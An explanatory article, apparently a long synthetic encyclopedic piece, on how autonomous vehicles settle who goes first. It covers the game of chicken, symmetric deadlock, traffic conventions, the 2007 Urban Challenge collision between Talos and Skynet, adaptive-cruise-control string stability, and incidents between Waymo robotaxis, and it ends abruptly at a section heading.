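# Deadlock, rivalry and collusion among autonomous vehicles sharing the road

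## Who goes first: the coordination problem on the road

An autonomous vehicle is driven entirely by software, with no human ready to take the wheel. A robotaxi is an autonomous vehicle that carries paying riders. Several companies build autonomous vehicles, each with its own software, and these vehicles encounter one another as well as human drivers. Most encounters are uneventful, but trouble can start at a contested maneuver, a movement that two or more vehicles need to make through the same space at the same time, such as a merge or a crossing without signals. One vehicle has to go first, and the vehicles may have no common designer who decided which.

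The simplest case is a residential street with parked cars down both sides and room for one car between them. Two cars enter from opposite ends and meet in the middle. Each has a space behind it to back into, and the street would clear in a few seconds if either one did. The economist Thomas Schelling posed the same puzzle in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asking which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. He answered that the logic of the situation does not settle it, because each driver backs up only if they expect the other not to, and the other's choice depends on the same kind of guess about them.

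If each car waits for the other to move, neither moves, and the result is a deadlock. If both back out, find the street clear, drive in and meet again, the result is a livelock, in which the cars keep moving but make no progress. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of autonomous vehicles from a single company blocking one another at narrow intersections without signals and in parking lots.

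### How a driving policy works

The software in an autonomous vehicle has roughly three jobs. It perceives by turning the output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. It predicts where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Then it plans a path and a speed. The driving policy is the part that turns what the vehicle perceives into steering, braking and acceleration.

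*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) describes a controller for two cars whose paths cross at an intersection. For each acceleration on a short list, the controller projects both cars 1.5 seconds ahead and adds up three penalties: one for driving slower or faster than the desired speed, one for hard acceleration or braking, and one that rises steeply as the predicted gap between the cars falls below a safe distance. It applies the acceleration with the lowest total, then repeats the process. In physical tests on one-tenth-scale cars, this loop ran 100 times a second.

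The predicted gap depends on what the other car does, and the other car may be running a similar calculation. Kataria and colleagues therefore built two versions. One treats the cars as equals and looks for a pair of actions in which each is the best reply to the other (a Nash equilibrium). The other makes one car the leader, which picks its action by anticipating the follower's best reply (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Some planners use two levels. The 2025 survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* describes a roundabout planner in which the upper level decides which car yields and the lower level works out how to drive the maneuver safely.

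Engineers wrote the rules of that small controller by hand. They can also train a neural network to match what human drivers did in recorded scenes, or train a policy by self-play, in simulation against copies of itself. These methods can be mixed, and the choice affects who goes first. An engineer can read a hand-written rule about yielding. A policy that imitates people picks up some of their yielding habits, though the people in the recordings were mostly dealing with other people. Self-play produces whatever habits happened to work among the copies.

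### The game of chicken

The meeting on the narrow street is a game of chicken, in which each of two players prefers to go while the other yields, and the worst result is for both to go. The table gives each car's loss in seconds. C is the loss from a crash, converted into seconds so it can be compared with delay.

| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | A loses C, B loses C | A loses 0, B loses 5 |
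| **Car A yields** | A loses 5, B loses 0 | A loses 10, B loses 10 |

Suppose A goes and B yields. If A yielded instead, it would lose 10 seconds rather than 0, and if B went instead, it would lose C rather than 5. Neither gains by changing alone, so the combination is an equilibrium. The reverse, with B going and A yielding, is an equilibrium for the same reasons.

Equilibrium selection is game theorists' term for settling on one of several equilibria. Qi and colleagues mention two standard criteria for it. Payoff dominance picks an equilibrium that is better for everyone, and risk dominance picks the one that is safer for a player unsure what the other will do. Neither criterion helps here, because swapping the labels A and B turns one equilibrium into the other, so any argument for one applies equally to the other.

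There is a third equilibrium, in which the two cars behave alike. Each goes with some probability p and yields otherwise. For a car to have no reason to favor one action, going and yielding must cost the same on average. Going costs C if the other car also goes and nothing if it yields, which averages pC. Yielding costs 5 if the other goes and 10 if it yields, which averages 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p. Setting the two equal gives

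pC = 10 − 5p, so p = 10/(C + 5).

With C = 995, p is 0.01. Both cars then wait in 0.99 × 0.99 of rounds, or about 98%. Exactly one goes in just under 2%, and both go in one round out of 10,000. Each car loses 9.95 seconds per round on average. A coin toss that both could see would cut the average to 2.5 seconds, because one car would lose nothing and the other 5. Setting C at 995 seconds treats a crash as equivalent to less than 17 minutes of delay, which is very low. If C is a hundred times larger, p falls to about 0.0001 and the cars almost never move.

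If the cars replayed this round with the same odds until at least one of them went, they would need about 50 rounds on average. This illustrates how caution on both sides produces a standstill, but it does not solve the repeated game. When more rounds may follow, two cars that both yield lose 10 seconds and then face the same problem again, so mutual waiting is worse than the table shows and going becomes more attractive. If each car must use the same odds in every round, the loss from mutual waiting becomes 10 + pC, the condition becomes Cp² + 5p = 10, and p rises to about 0.098. Even this is only one of many equilibria. A policy could also raise its odds of going as the wait lengthens, or react to what the other car did in the last round.

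Always proceeding or always stopping works no better than proceeding with a fixed probability. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark of driving scenes in which other road users do not reveal their intentions, includes a game-of-chicken scenario. Software that always proceeds in this scenario hits the cars that have committed to going, and software that always stops ends up in deadlock.

Schelling considered another approach, in which a driver visibly gives up the freedom to yield. He suggested in a footnote, not altogether seriously, that the formal solution to the right-of-way problem might be that whoever first becomes fully and visibly insured wins. That driver has no reason left to avoid an accident, so the other must yield. This works only if one driver commits first, because two who commit at the same moment end up in the cell marked C.

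### Identical cars and incompatible cars

Two cars that start in mirror-image positions at equal speeds cannot settle who goes first if both run the same deterministic policy, one that always produces the same output from the same input. Each policy receives the same observations, described from its own car's position, and so produces the same action. The cars then move by mirror-image amounts, so their observations match again at the next step and every step after it. A state in which one car goes and the other yields is not a mirror image of itself, so the cars can never reach it. They can both stop, both creep forward and retreat, or both drive into each other. Adding a memory or a timer to the policy does not help, because both memories hold the same thing and both timers run out together.

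The cars lack symmetry breaking, meaning anything that makes two vehicles in the same position take different roles. A random draw made separately inside each car would eventually provide it, and so would one car arriving noticeably earlier.

Solving for an equilibrium does not necessarily settle who goes first. The equal-status controller of Kataria and colleagues searches every pair of actions for the one with the lowest combined cost, then carries out its own car's half. When two mirror-image pairs tie, the published algorithm keeps whichever it examined first. A copy in the other car goes through the same list from its own side and keeps the matching pair, so both cars take the same action even though each plan has them taking different ones.

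Hardware tests suggest that the argument matters in practice, even though real streets are never perfectly symmetric. In simulation, two cars that started from rest in symmetric positions both yielded and stayed where they were. The physical cars did the same, even though their processors were not synchronized, their motors responded with a delay and their position estimates contained errors. When the team started one car 1.2 meters from the intersection and the other 1.0 meters from it, a passing order emerged. In simulation, starting one car at 0.4 meters per second and the other from rest had the same effect.

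A small difference was enough to break the standstill, but the ordinary noise of the hardware was too small or of the wrong kind. A plausible reason is that the controller chooses from a short list of actions, and a difference matters only if it changes which action has the lowest cost. The cost formula also has no term that grows with the time already spent waiting, so if stopping has the lowest cost now and neither car has moved, it will have the lowest cost at the next step too. The tests used slow model cars in one laboratory, with a single outcome reported for each hardware setup, so they show that the standstill can survive real-world noise but give little evidence of how often it would.

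Cars running different software don't mirror each other, but their rules can conflict. A's designer might sensibly decide that the car nearer a gap in the parked cars should yield, while B's designer, just as sensibly, decides that the later arrival should. If A arrives first and is also nearer a gap, both cars yield under their own rules and end up in a deadlock. If A arrives second and B is nearer a gap, both cars go forward, which can lead to a near miss.

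Qi and colleagues distinguish these failures using an example of two robots and two charging bays that each hold one robot. Robots of different designs may each make a sensible choice and still pick the same bay, because neither knows what the other chose. Robots with identical strategies that start from the same spot must pick the same bay. The two failures need different remedies. Copies of one program already share a rule about who yields but need some difference between them for the rule to apply to, while different programs already have many differences and need a shared rule about which one decides who yields.

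Writing a priority into the software can cause either deadlock or a collision. Qi and colleagues point out that a car programmed to claim priority will meet other cars running the same policy. Kataria and colleagues tested this by giving both cars the same role. Two followers both yielded and stopped, while two leaders collided in the hardware test. The simulation had counted the two-leader case as safe, with one car yielding to the other, and Kataria and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the physical cars' estimates of position and speed. But the simulation also recorded a minimum distance of 2.3 centimeters between the cars' centers. Even these model cars would overlap at that distance, so it is doubtful that the simulated outcome was safe. Qi and colleagues propose leaving a car's role undecided until the other vehicle's movement favors one.

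### Focal points and conventions

People constantly solve problems like this, often without speaking. Schelling gave an admittedly unscientific sample puzzles in which two people win a prize only if their answers match. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 of 42 chose heads. Asked where in New York City they would go to meet someone without having agreed on a place, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Asked when, nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling noted that many of the respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain why so many chose the station. An answer that stands out in this way is called a focal point. It works because each person expects the other to notice it and to expect the same in return.

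Focal points can also settle who gets the worse role, which is the problem on the narrow street. In one of Schelling's puzzles, one player received a sheet marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. Each could change their own sheet or leave it as it was. If exactly one X remained, its holder got $3 and the other player $2; otherwise neither got anything. Of the players who started with the X, 18 of 22 left it in place. Of those with the blank sheet, 14 of 19 left it blank and accepted the smaller prize, because the existing arrangement was the only thing each player could expect the other to go by.

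Schelling thought that finding such a clue depends more on imagination than on logic, and on who the players are and what they know about each other. This is difficult for software because policies from separate companies have in common only what their designers or training data happened to put in both, whereas two drivers from the same town share a great deal that neither has ever put into words.

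The philosopher David Lewis drew on Schelling's work in *Convention* (1969) to explain how a solution becomes a habit. In his first, rough definition, a regularity in a population's behavior in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. The situation must also be a coordination problem, one where interests mostly coincide and at least two stable solutions exist. One of his examples is which side of the road to drive on. Each driver keeps right because the others do, though left would work as well.

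Another of his examples is closer to the narrow street, since the two parties must do different things. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To restore the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents settled on the original caller ringing back. The same rule gave the two people different actions because it referred to a difference between them that both knew about.

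The narrow street fits Lewis's account better than the name "chicken" suggests. Lewis asks for solutions in which nobody would have been better off had any one person, themselves or someone else, acted differently. When two teenagers drive at each other, the one who swerves would rather the other had swerved too, so that outcome fails the test. On the narrow street, a car that yields loses 5 seconds if the other goes and 10 if the other also yields, as the table above shows. Both outcomes in which one car goes and the other yields pass the test. The cars' interests conflict only over those 5 seconds, so a convention would benefit both, including the one that yields, as long as both use the same one.

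Lewis explains that people arrive at a convention by following precedent, but any precedent can be read in several ways. If I called you yesterday and called back when we were cut off, and today you called me, then "the original caller calls back" means you should call, while "I call back" means I should. Lewis answers that people mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the rest. The same ambiguity arises when one car backed up for another yesterday. It may have been the later arrival, the smaller car or the one nearer a gap, and two separately trained policies may generalize from the episode differently.

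Conventions can start through tacit coordination, in which people adjust to one another's behavior without messages or agreement. Drivers at a lane closure do this when they fall into taking turns, one from each lane. Tacit coordination can also work against outsiders. In Lewis's example, firms that dare not agree openly on prices, because that would be an illegal conspiracy, reach an understanding by watching and following one another's prices. The equivalent on the road would be a fleet whose cars open gaps for each other at a merge and close them to everyone else. This would be collusion, which is coordination among some vehicles that benefits them at the expense of other road users.

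### Where the rules of the road run out

Traffic law provides conventions for the common cases. Under the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, the first vehicle to reach an intersection without signs has the right of way, and in a tie a driver gives way to the vehicle on the right. The same order applies at a four-way stop. Like the Oberlin telephone rule, this is a single instruction under which two drivers act differently. But if four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so under the rule all four must wait.

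The rule of the right doesn't settle who goes first when two cars meet head-on, since neither is to the right of the other. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, which puts the intersection rule into law, applies its tie-break to vehicles that enter from different highways. Section 21661 covers roads too narrow for two vehicles to pass. The driver going downhill must yield and, if necessary, back up to where there is room. But the section applies only "upon any grade," so it doesn't require either driver to reverse on a flat street.

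A traffic light works like a coin toss that both drivers can see, showing one of them green and the other red. There are no lights in the middle of a residential block, so drivers there flash their headlights, wave, or simply move. Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* recommends that drivers at a four-way stop roll slowly forward to show that they intend to go. A driverless car can't wave, but it can roll forward. If the car opposite runs the same policy, however, both may roll forward at the same moment and then brake when they detect each other moving. If this happens several times in a row, the signal has turned the deadlock into a livelock.

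This problem usually doesn't arise, because one car arrives first and both act on that. But this works only if both perceive the same order. If the cars arrive a tenth of a second apart and each can misjudge the other's arrival by two tenths, both may conclude that they came second and wait, or that they came first and go. Human drivers have the same trouble when they arrive almost together, and they settle who goes first with a glance or a wave.

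The other car must also follow the rule. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the planner's payoffs include a first-come-first-go term, and its decisions were safe and efficient when the neighboring car obeyed that rule. The paper also tests a case where the planner's car arrived first and the neighbor did not yield. A planner has to allow for this when someone else wrote the neighbor's software. A third car complicates the decision. When the planner treated each neighbor as a separate two-car game and took the more cautious of the two answers, it yielded in a scene where it had chosen to go after considering all three cars together.

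## Separately built vehicles on closed roads: the 2007 Urban Challenge and cruise-control convoys

A shared rule about who goes first helps only if both vehicles recognize when it applies. On November 3, 2007, eleven driverless vehicles, each from a different team, shared the streets of a disused air base in Victorville, California, in the Urban Challenge, a race organized by the US military's research agency, DARPA. Each vehicle had to cover 60 miles in three missions while obeying the California traffic code, among human-driven cars that DARPA supplied as extra traffic. So the teams all had the same right-of-way rules, but each wrote its own software. A DARPA chase car followed each robot, and its driver could pause the robot by radio.

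About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's vehicle, Talos, and Cornell's, Skynet, collided at low speed. Both vehicles had logged what their sensors and planners were doing, and the teams pooled the logs. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) uses them to reconstruct the accident from inside each vehicle.

### How Talos and Skynet collided

Both vehicles needed to turn onto the same one-way road. Skynet got to the intersection first but had trouble making the turn. Cornell's software represented each lane as a shape drawn between map points and would not plan a path outside it. At this sharp corner, the shape left out much of the real lane, and concrete barriers filled part of what remained, so a small error in the laser readings could make the lane look blocked. Skynet entered the turn and braked for an obstacle that did not exist.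 The false detection lasted about two seconds, long enough for the software to declare the lane blocked and back the vehicle up toward the stop line. Skynet then drove forward and stopped again. This time the software started a timer and waited, because its engineers had ruled out a second reverse in this situation to prevent a single-vehicle livelock, an endless loop of backing up and advancing.

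Talos was queued behind Skynet's chase car. Because a bug had made the lane three meters too wide on the left in Talos's internal map, Talos left the queue and drove up beside the chase car to the stop line. There, its software checked for traffic coming from the left and found none.

Talos's software gave way to other vehicles, but it did not recognize Skynet as one. It classified objects as static or moving, and counted an object as moving only above 3 meters per second. Because Skynet was stopped or creeping, it appeared as a cluster of static objects. The software also did not keep its usual buffer in front of and behind static objects inside an intersection, because MIT's engineers had assumed these would be things like signposts, traffic islands and overhanging trees. Talos therefore planned a path around Skynet's left side, much as it would have passed a parked car.

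The plan would have worked if Skynet had stayed still. As Talos pulled out to pass, a slight change in the laser data made Skynet's path look clear, and Skynet moved off at 1.5 meters per second. Its planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane that Cornell's software had drawn. Skynet's side lasers could not measure the speed of a vehicle alongside, and its front lasers detected Talos as a moving object only one second before impact. By then Skynet had barriers on its right and Talos closing in on its left.

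Talos was meanwhile steering right to line up with its new lane. Just over half a second before contact, its planner could no longer find a safe path, so it braked as hard as possible while keeping the steering from the last safe path. That steering led into Skynet. There was open road on the other side, but the planner treated the lane edge as a hard limit even though the road was one-way. MIT had tuned Talos to get inside its lane quickly because a qualifying test had required merging assertively through heavy traffic. Talos was moving at about 1.5 meters per second when the vehicles touched. Both had minor scrapes and finished the race.

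Talos's planner represented the road as empty, with some static objects beside it, and Skynet's represented its lane as having just cleared, so going was a sensible choice in both cases. This was different from the game of chicken, in which each driver knows the other is there and weighs the chance that the other will go. A higher penalty for crashing into another vehicle would have made little difference, because neither planner took the other vehicle's actions into account until it was too late.

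Apart from the lane-width bug, Fletcher and colleagues attribute the collision to hard trade-offs. A wall seen through a gap can appear to move when the vehicle itself is moving, and lowering the 3-meter-per-second threshold would have made Talos react to more walls as if they were traffic. MIT had earlier tried to identify vehicles explicitly, but the team dropped the vehicle category after a test in June 2007. In that test, the software briefly lost track of a car at an intersection, then picked it up again under a new identification number and treated it as a new arrival, so Talos went out of turn. Cornell's software put more effort into grouping laser readings into distinct objects, which occasionally produced an object that was not there.

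Either weakness would probably have been harmless on its own. A vehicle that stops and starts for no reason is a nuisance to a driver who recognizes it as a vehicle, and passing close to an object assumed to be static is safe if it really is static. Cornell could have tested Skynet for months against parked cars and well-behaved traffic without meeting a vehicle that treated it as a static object.

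### Other conflicts during the race

Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots. The only collision besides the one with Skynet also involved Talos, and happened ninety minutes earlier. Talos met Caroline, team CarOLO's vehicle, in an open area without lanes. Caroline was creeping toward it, but Talos's software again registered a static obstacle and kept shifting its path to squeeze between Caroline and a fence. Eventually no path was left, and Talos braked too late to avoid a collision. Caroline left the race shortly afterward.

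Two of the close calls began when a vehicle stopped and Talos's software treated the way as clear. In the first, Talos was waiting at an intersection for Odin, from the team VictorTango, to come through. Odin stopped before making its turn. Talos's software estimated how long an approaching vehicle would take to arrive, and for a stationary vehicle that time is infinite, so Talos set off. Odin also set off, and more quickly. Once Odin was moving fast enough for Talos's software to project its path, Talos braked and swerved left. The two vehicles resolved the conflict without help from DARPA.

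Over an hour later the same thing happened with Ben, the Ben Franklin Racing Team's vehicle, except that Ben moved off slowly. Talos's software classed Ben as a creeping static obstacle. Talos carried on across Ben's path, and Ben was the one that stopped. The software had filtered out the kind of signal that Manitoba's handbook recommends, a slow roll forward.

An hour into the race, a rule meant to get vehicles out of traffic jams also led to one. Knight Rider, from the University of Central Florida, was making no progress at an intersection, and Skynet was queuing behind it and two other cars. The race rules called for vehicles to enter a traffic-jam mode after a long wait. MIT's version could start a passing maneuver after ten seconds stuck behind a stationary vehicle. Skynet waited, then pulled into the oncoming lane to pass. Another vehicle, XAV-250, turned the corner and came straight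 toward it. DARPA paused both, then let XAV-250 drive by. Skynet could not get back into its own lane, so it pulled over and waited. Then Ben came around the same corner and stopped because Skynet was in the way, and Skynet's chase car had to move before Ben could pass.

In the other two cases, DARPA paused the vehicles before they touched. Caroline had turned left across Talos's path, and Ben had begun merging into a lane where DARPA had just paused Knight Rider.

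Seven incidents in six hours are weak evidence of how often such conflicts occur, because nobody counted the encounters that went smoothly, and Fletcher and colleagues report that there were many. Talos appears in five of the seven, but that may be partly because of whose logs were available. Some of the failures are also dated; a current robotaxi, for example, is unlikely to mistake a Chevrolet Tahoe for a signpost.

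The misread stop is harder to dismiss because, as Fletcher and colleagues point out, even perfect detection gives only a vehicle's current motion, and a stationary vehicle may be yielding, stuck or about to go. The people driving DARPA's traffic cars had the same difficulty with the robots. They couldn't make eye contact, so they watched the front wheels for a hint of what each robot would do. DARPA staff ended several of these conflicts, but robotaxis that block one another on city streets have no chase car behind them.

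### Cruise control and string stability

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a speed the driver has chosen and slows it when necessary to hold a gap to the car ahead. A car using ACC is not an autonomous vehicle, because the driver remains responsible. The cars also don't compete for priority, since their order is already settled and the car behind always adjusts to the one in front. ACC is still useful evidence because researchers have put cars from many manufacturers in line on real roads and recorded what happens when each controller responds only to the car ahead of it.

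They test for string stability, which means that a disturbance in speed does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. If every car slows 1.2 times as much as the car ahead of it, and the leader's speed dips by 1 meter per second, the next five cars' speeds dip by 1.2, 1.44, 1.73, 2.07 and 2.49 meters per second. If the line was traveling at 20 meters per second and the ratio stayed the same, the seventeenth car behind the leader would stop. With a ratio of 0.8, the fifth car behind the leader would slow by only 0.33 meters per second.

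Slow reactions are the main reason disturbances grow. Suppose a car slows by 1 meter per second and its follower does the same one second later. The gap between them shrinks by 1 meter. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) usually measures its gap in seconds, so the target distance also shrinks as speed falls. With a 2-second setting, the target falls by 2 meters, and the follower has more room than it needs. With a 0.8-second setting, the target falls by only 0.8 meters, which leaves the follower too close. It then has to go slower than the car ahead for a while to reopen the gap, so the next car back has to respond to a larger drop in speed.

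Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, used a simple model of such a controller. Leaving out the sensor delay, it is

acceleration = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(u − v),

where s is the gap, η the gap at standstill, T the time-gap setting, v the car's own speed and u the speed of the car ahead. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. If both are positive, a car behind a steady leader always settles back to its proper gap. String stability demands more. The general condition that Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give for models of this type works out here to

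k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

A controller can therefore pass every test behind a steady leader and still amplify disturbances in a line.

Gunter and colleagues drove seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles. In each test, a single car on ACC followed a lead car that drove a set pattern of speeds. The team fitted the model to the recordings separately for the shortest and longest gap settings. All seven cars were string unstable at both. For a full-size sedan at its shortest setting, the fitted values were k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and T = 0.819, which put the left side of the condition at about 0.59, far short of the 2 needed for string stability. With the same k₁ and k₂, the car would need a gap of about 2.5 seconds, even without sensor delay. Its longest setting gave a gap of about 2 seconds, but the fitted reactions were much weaker there, so the left side came to only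 0.74.

The team tested this with a convoy of seven of these sedans behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. The drop of 6 miles per hour grew to 25 by the last car, an average factor of about 1.23 per car, which is close to the ratio in the example above. The last car fell below the minimum speed for its ACC, and the system handed control back to the driver. The fitted model had underestimated the slowdown, predicting that the last car would stay above that minimum.

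Some disturbances can shrink even in a string-unstable convoy. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) had also found a 2015 luxury electric car to be string unstable, but in their simulations convoys of moderate size damped some disturbances.

### Convoys of mixed makes

The test with seven identical sedans could not show whether different controllers would cancel out one another's faults. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run convoys of mixed makes and published the recordings as a database called OpenACC. *An open database of car-following experiments* (2020) describes the first release, which covered 16 vehicles, 11 of them with ACC. The collection has since grown to 22 ACC cars and five test campaigns, according to *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*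 (2026).

In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) tested a line of ten cars from Tesla, Mercedes-Benz, Jaguar, BMW, Audi, Toyota and Mazda at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary, varying the cars' order and gap settings. On a nearly flat circular track, a robotic lead car braked and sped up again on a fixed program, at convoy speeds of 30 and 40 kilometers per hour. The table shows how the disturbance typically changed between the first follower and the last. It also shows how much traffic flow the convoy lost while speeding up again in three runs where the leader slowed from 40 to 20 kilometers per hour.

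| Gap setting | Size of the disturbance by the last car | Flow lost while speeding up (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | More than doubled | 407 |
| Medium | Roughly unchanged | 106 |
| Long | Roughly halved | 4 |

The result held across the different car orders, so mixing manufacturers neither caused nor eliminated the instability. The gap setting mattered far more, but longer gaps reduced traffic flow. Only the short setting matched the flow of human drivers at steady speed, about 2,000 vehicles per hour, and the long setting consistently had the lowest flow after a disturbance.

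On a second track, which had hills and curves, disturbances grew at every setting. The leader tried to hold a constant speed, so the disturbances came from the road. In one short-gap run at a target of 30 kilometers per hour, a change from downhill to uphill slowed the front of the convoy to 26 and the last car to almost 10. No cars crashed during the campaign, but a driver or an automatic emergency brake had to intervene several times.

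On the hilly track, when Ciuffo and colleagues switched the one or two cars in the middle of a short-gap convoy to the long gap, the cars behind them needed 8 to 22.5% less energy at the wheels with no change to their own settings. Drivers choosing a gap and manufacturers choosing the defaults have little reason to consider this saving. *OpenACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2022) explains that ACC counts as a comfort option under the driver's responsibility, so manufacturers have no explicit regulatory requirements to meet. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow responses of commercial systems to a preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which is a reasonable aim for the people in one car but creates a problem for the cars behind.

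One of the ten cars, the Toyota, appeared to damp disturbances on both tracks at every setting. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that its place in the line may explain this. If more tests confirmed that the car itself damps disturbances, a commercial controller would already have achieved string stability without communicating with other cars.

It is less clear whether ACC is worse than human driving, a comparison Gunter and colleagues left open. In the hilly tests at ZalaZONE, cars in human-driven convoys needed on average 11 to 17% more energy than their leader, compared with 24 to 29% more for ACC at the short gap. But the drivers had instructions to close widening gaps and received radio warnings of trouble ahead. The 2026 paper on human variability contrasts a convoy of 25 human drivers in Hefei, China, which damped disturbances, with an ACC convoy that amplified them. But the ACC convoy was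 simulated, with settings from the tests by Gunter and colleagues. Korbmacher and colleagues, however, recount a 2008 experiment in which 22 human drivers on a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle.

The evidence on commercial ACC is also aging, since the Hungarian cars were model years 2016 to 2019. In *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the OpenACC recordings and found over 85% fewer critical safety events among electric cars on ACC than among combustion cars. They compared individual pairs of cars, with 269 electric followers and only 57 combustion ones. Smoother following within a pair doesn't necessarily make a whole line stable, and Ciuffo and colleagues had found no difference in string stability between electric and other cars.

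*Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) describes a newer test, using research vehicles that share data. Each car in a four-vehicle convoy responds to the two cars ahead of it where possible. The design requires its response to a disturbance from either car to be at most half as large as the disturbance, so two equal disturbances ahead cannot add up to a larger one behind. The chosen settings met this requirement. The approach depends on the cars ahead transmitting their data, which a manufacturer cannot assume a competitor's car will do.

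This fault is fairly easy to check for in controllers that work alone. In a convoy, each car affects only the cars behind it, so Gunter and colleagues could detect the instability by testing one car behind a leader that followed a fixed speed pattern. At a merge or on a narrow street, however, each vehicle's movement changes what the other does next. Tests with a scripted partner cannot show how two reacting policies will behave together, so researchers also use cross-play, which puts separately trained policies in the same scene.

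## Robotaxis of one company blocking one another

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, sends software updates to its whole fleet. Its cars therefore meet near-copies of themselves on public streets every day, and the company could give them any rule about who goes first. Even so, bystanders have repeatedly filmed Waymos blocking one another.

Three mechanisms can produce such a jam. In symmetric waiting, two cars running the same policy meet in matching positions, and both give way or both advance and brake together. In a shared reaction, one obstacle stops many cars because every copy of the software responds to it the same way, even if the cars don't need the same space. In a shared dependency failure, all the cars rely on one outside service, such as staff who handle their requests for help, and they stop when that service falls behind. The mechanisms are easy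 to confuse on video because each looks like a row of stopped cars.

### The December 6 standoff

On December 6, 2025, a TikTok user filmed three empty Waymos, two of them touching, blocking a dead-end street in San Francisco. *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) reports that one of the touching cars faced uphill and the other had apparently been pulling out of a driveway. The third had stopped nearby, blocking a resident who had just driven out of his garage. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* and ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) say the third car arrived from the opposite direction, but Landymore's *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo* says it followed the other two in.

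The recording starts after the contact, and the only account of what happened before it is Waymo's statement that two unoccupied cars "made minor contact at a low speed" during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street. Waymo added that its roadside team drove the cars back to the depot by hand. A second clip shows a person in a vest at the scene, and SFist reports that one car played a recorded message: "I can't move at the moment, but help is on the way." Nobody has published how long the street was blocked.

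Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that autonomous vehicles rely on rigid rules where people use eye contact and body language, so the vehicles can hesitate when several meet. Carscoops described a robot politely waiting while no other robot would move.

A more ordinary explanation fits the evidence at least as well. A driverless car that has just hit something has good reason to stay put until a person has checked for damage, and the recorded message suggests that the car had already stopped trying to move. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* gives this explanation, describing two cars frozen after a collision and a third waiting for the path to clear. The third car would probably have waited behind any two crashed vehicles. It could perhaps have backed up to let the resident out, but that would not have freed the other Waymos.

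Any failure to coordinate most likely happened in the unrecorded seconds before the cars touched, when both moved into the same space. In the game of chicken, that would be closer to both cars going than to both yielding. Waymo said it was looking into the December contact but has not released logs like those used to explain the collision between Talos and Skynet.

### Two cars, one space

Contact between two Waymo cars at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport is better documented. LatestLY (2025) reports that it happened on July 30, 2025. According to the same report, Waymo confirmed the incident and said neither car had passengers. Teslarati's *Two driverless Waymo cars collide at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* describes a video in which the front left panel of one car rests against the front passenger door of the other.

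A Waymo crash report to the federal government, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), appears to describe the same event. The government withheld the name of the site, but the month, the kind of parking lot and the points of contact match. One Waymo backed out of its stall and stopped, preparing to go forward and to the left. The Waymo in the next stall on the left then began backing out. The first car moved forward and struck the right side of the second car, which was still reversing. The report gives a speed of 5 miles per hour. Both cars were driving themselves, and both were towed away.

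This incident resembles the close call between Talos and Odin in the Urban Challenge, where a stopped vehicle was about to go and the other treated the way as clear. The second Waymo started to reverse while the first was stationary, and the report doesn't include either car's prediction of the other's movement. Two copies of the same software failed to coordinate, but neither car waited too long, so this was not symmetric waiting.

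Parking lots bring many Waymos close together at low speed. In a San Francisco lot in 2024, the cars honked at one another, a milder nuisance than blocking. A horn can warn a human driver who hasn't noticed a car, but it adds little information when two cars have already detected each other.

The best candidate for symmetric waiting is a clip that viewers nicknamed "Waymo Chicken." DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes two driverless cars meeting head-on in a street wide enough for only one. They hesitated and repeatedly tried to edge past each other, and the person who posted the clip called it "10 minutes of amusement." If that description is accurate, the cars were in a livelock for at least part of the time. California's rule for narrow roads would have determined which car had to yield only if the street was on a slope.

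This evidence is weak because it comes from one short news item about one short video. Each car might have had just as much trouble getting past a parked van, in which case their matching policies did not cause the problem. One or both may also have been waiting for advice from staff. Waymo could tell these explanations apart by replaying the scene in simulation with a stationary object in place of one car. If the other car still edged back and forth, the cause would be the narrow gap.

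### One obstacle, many copies

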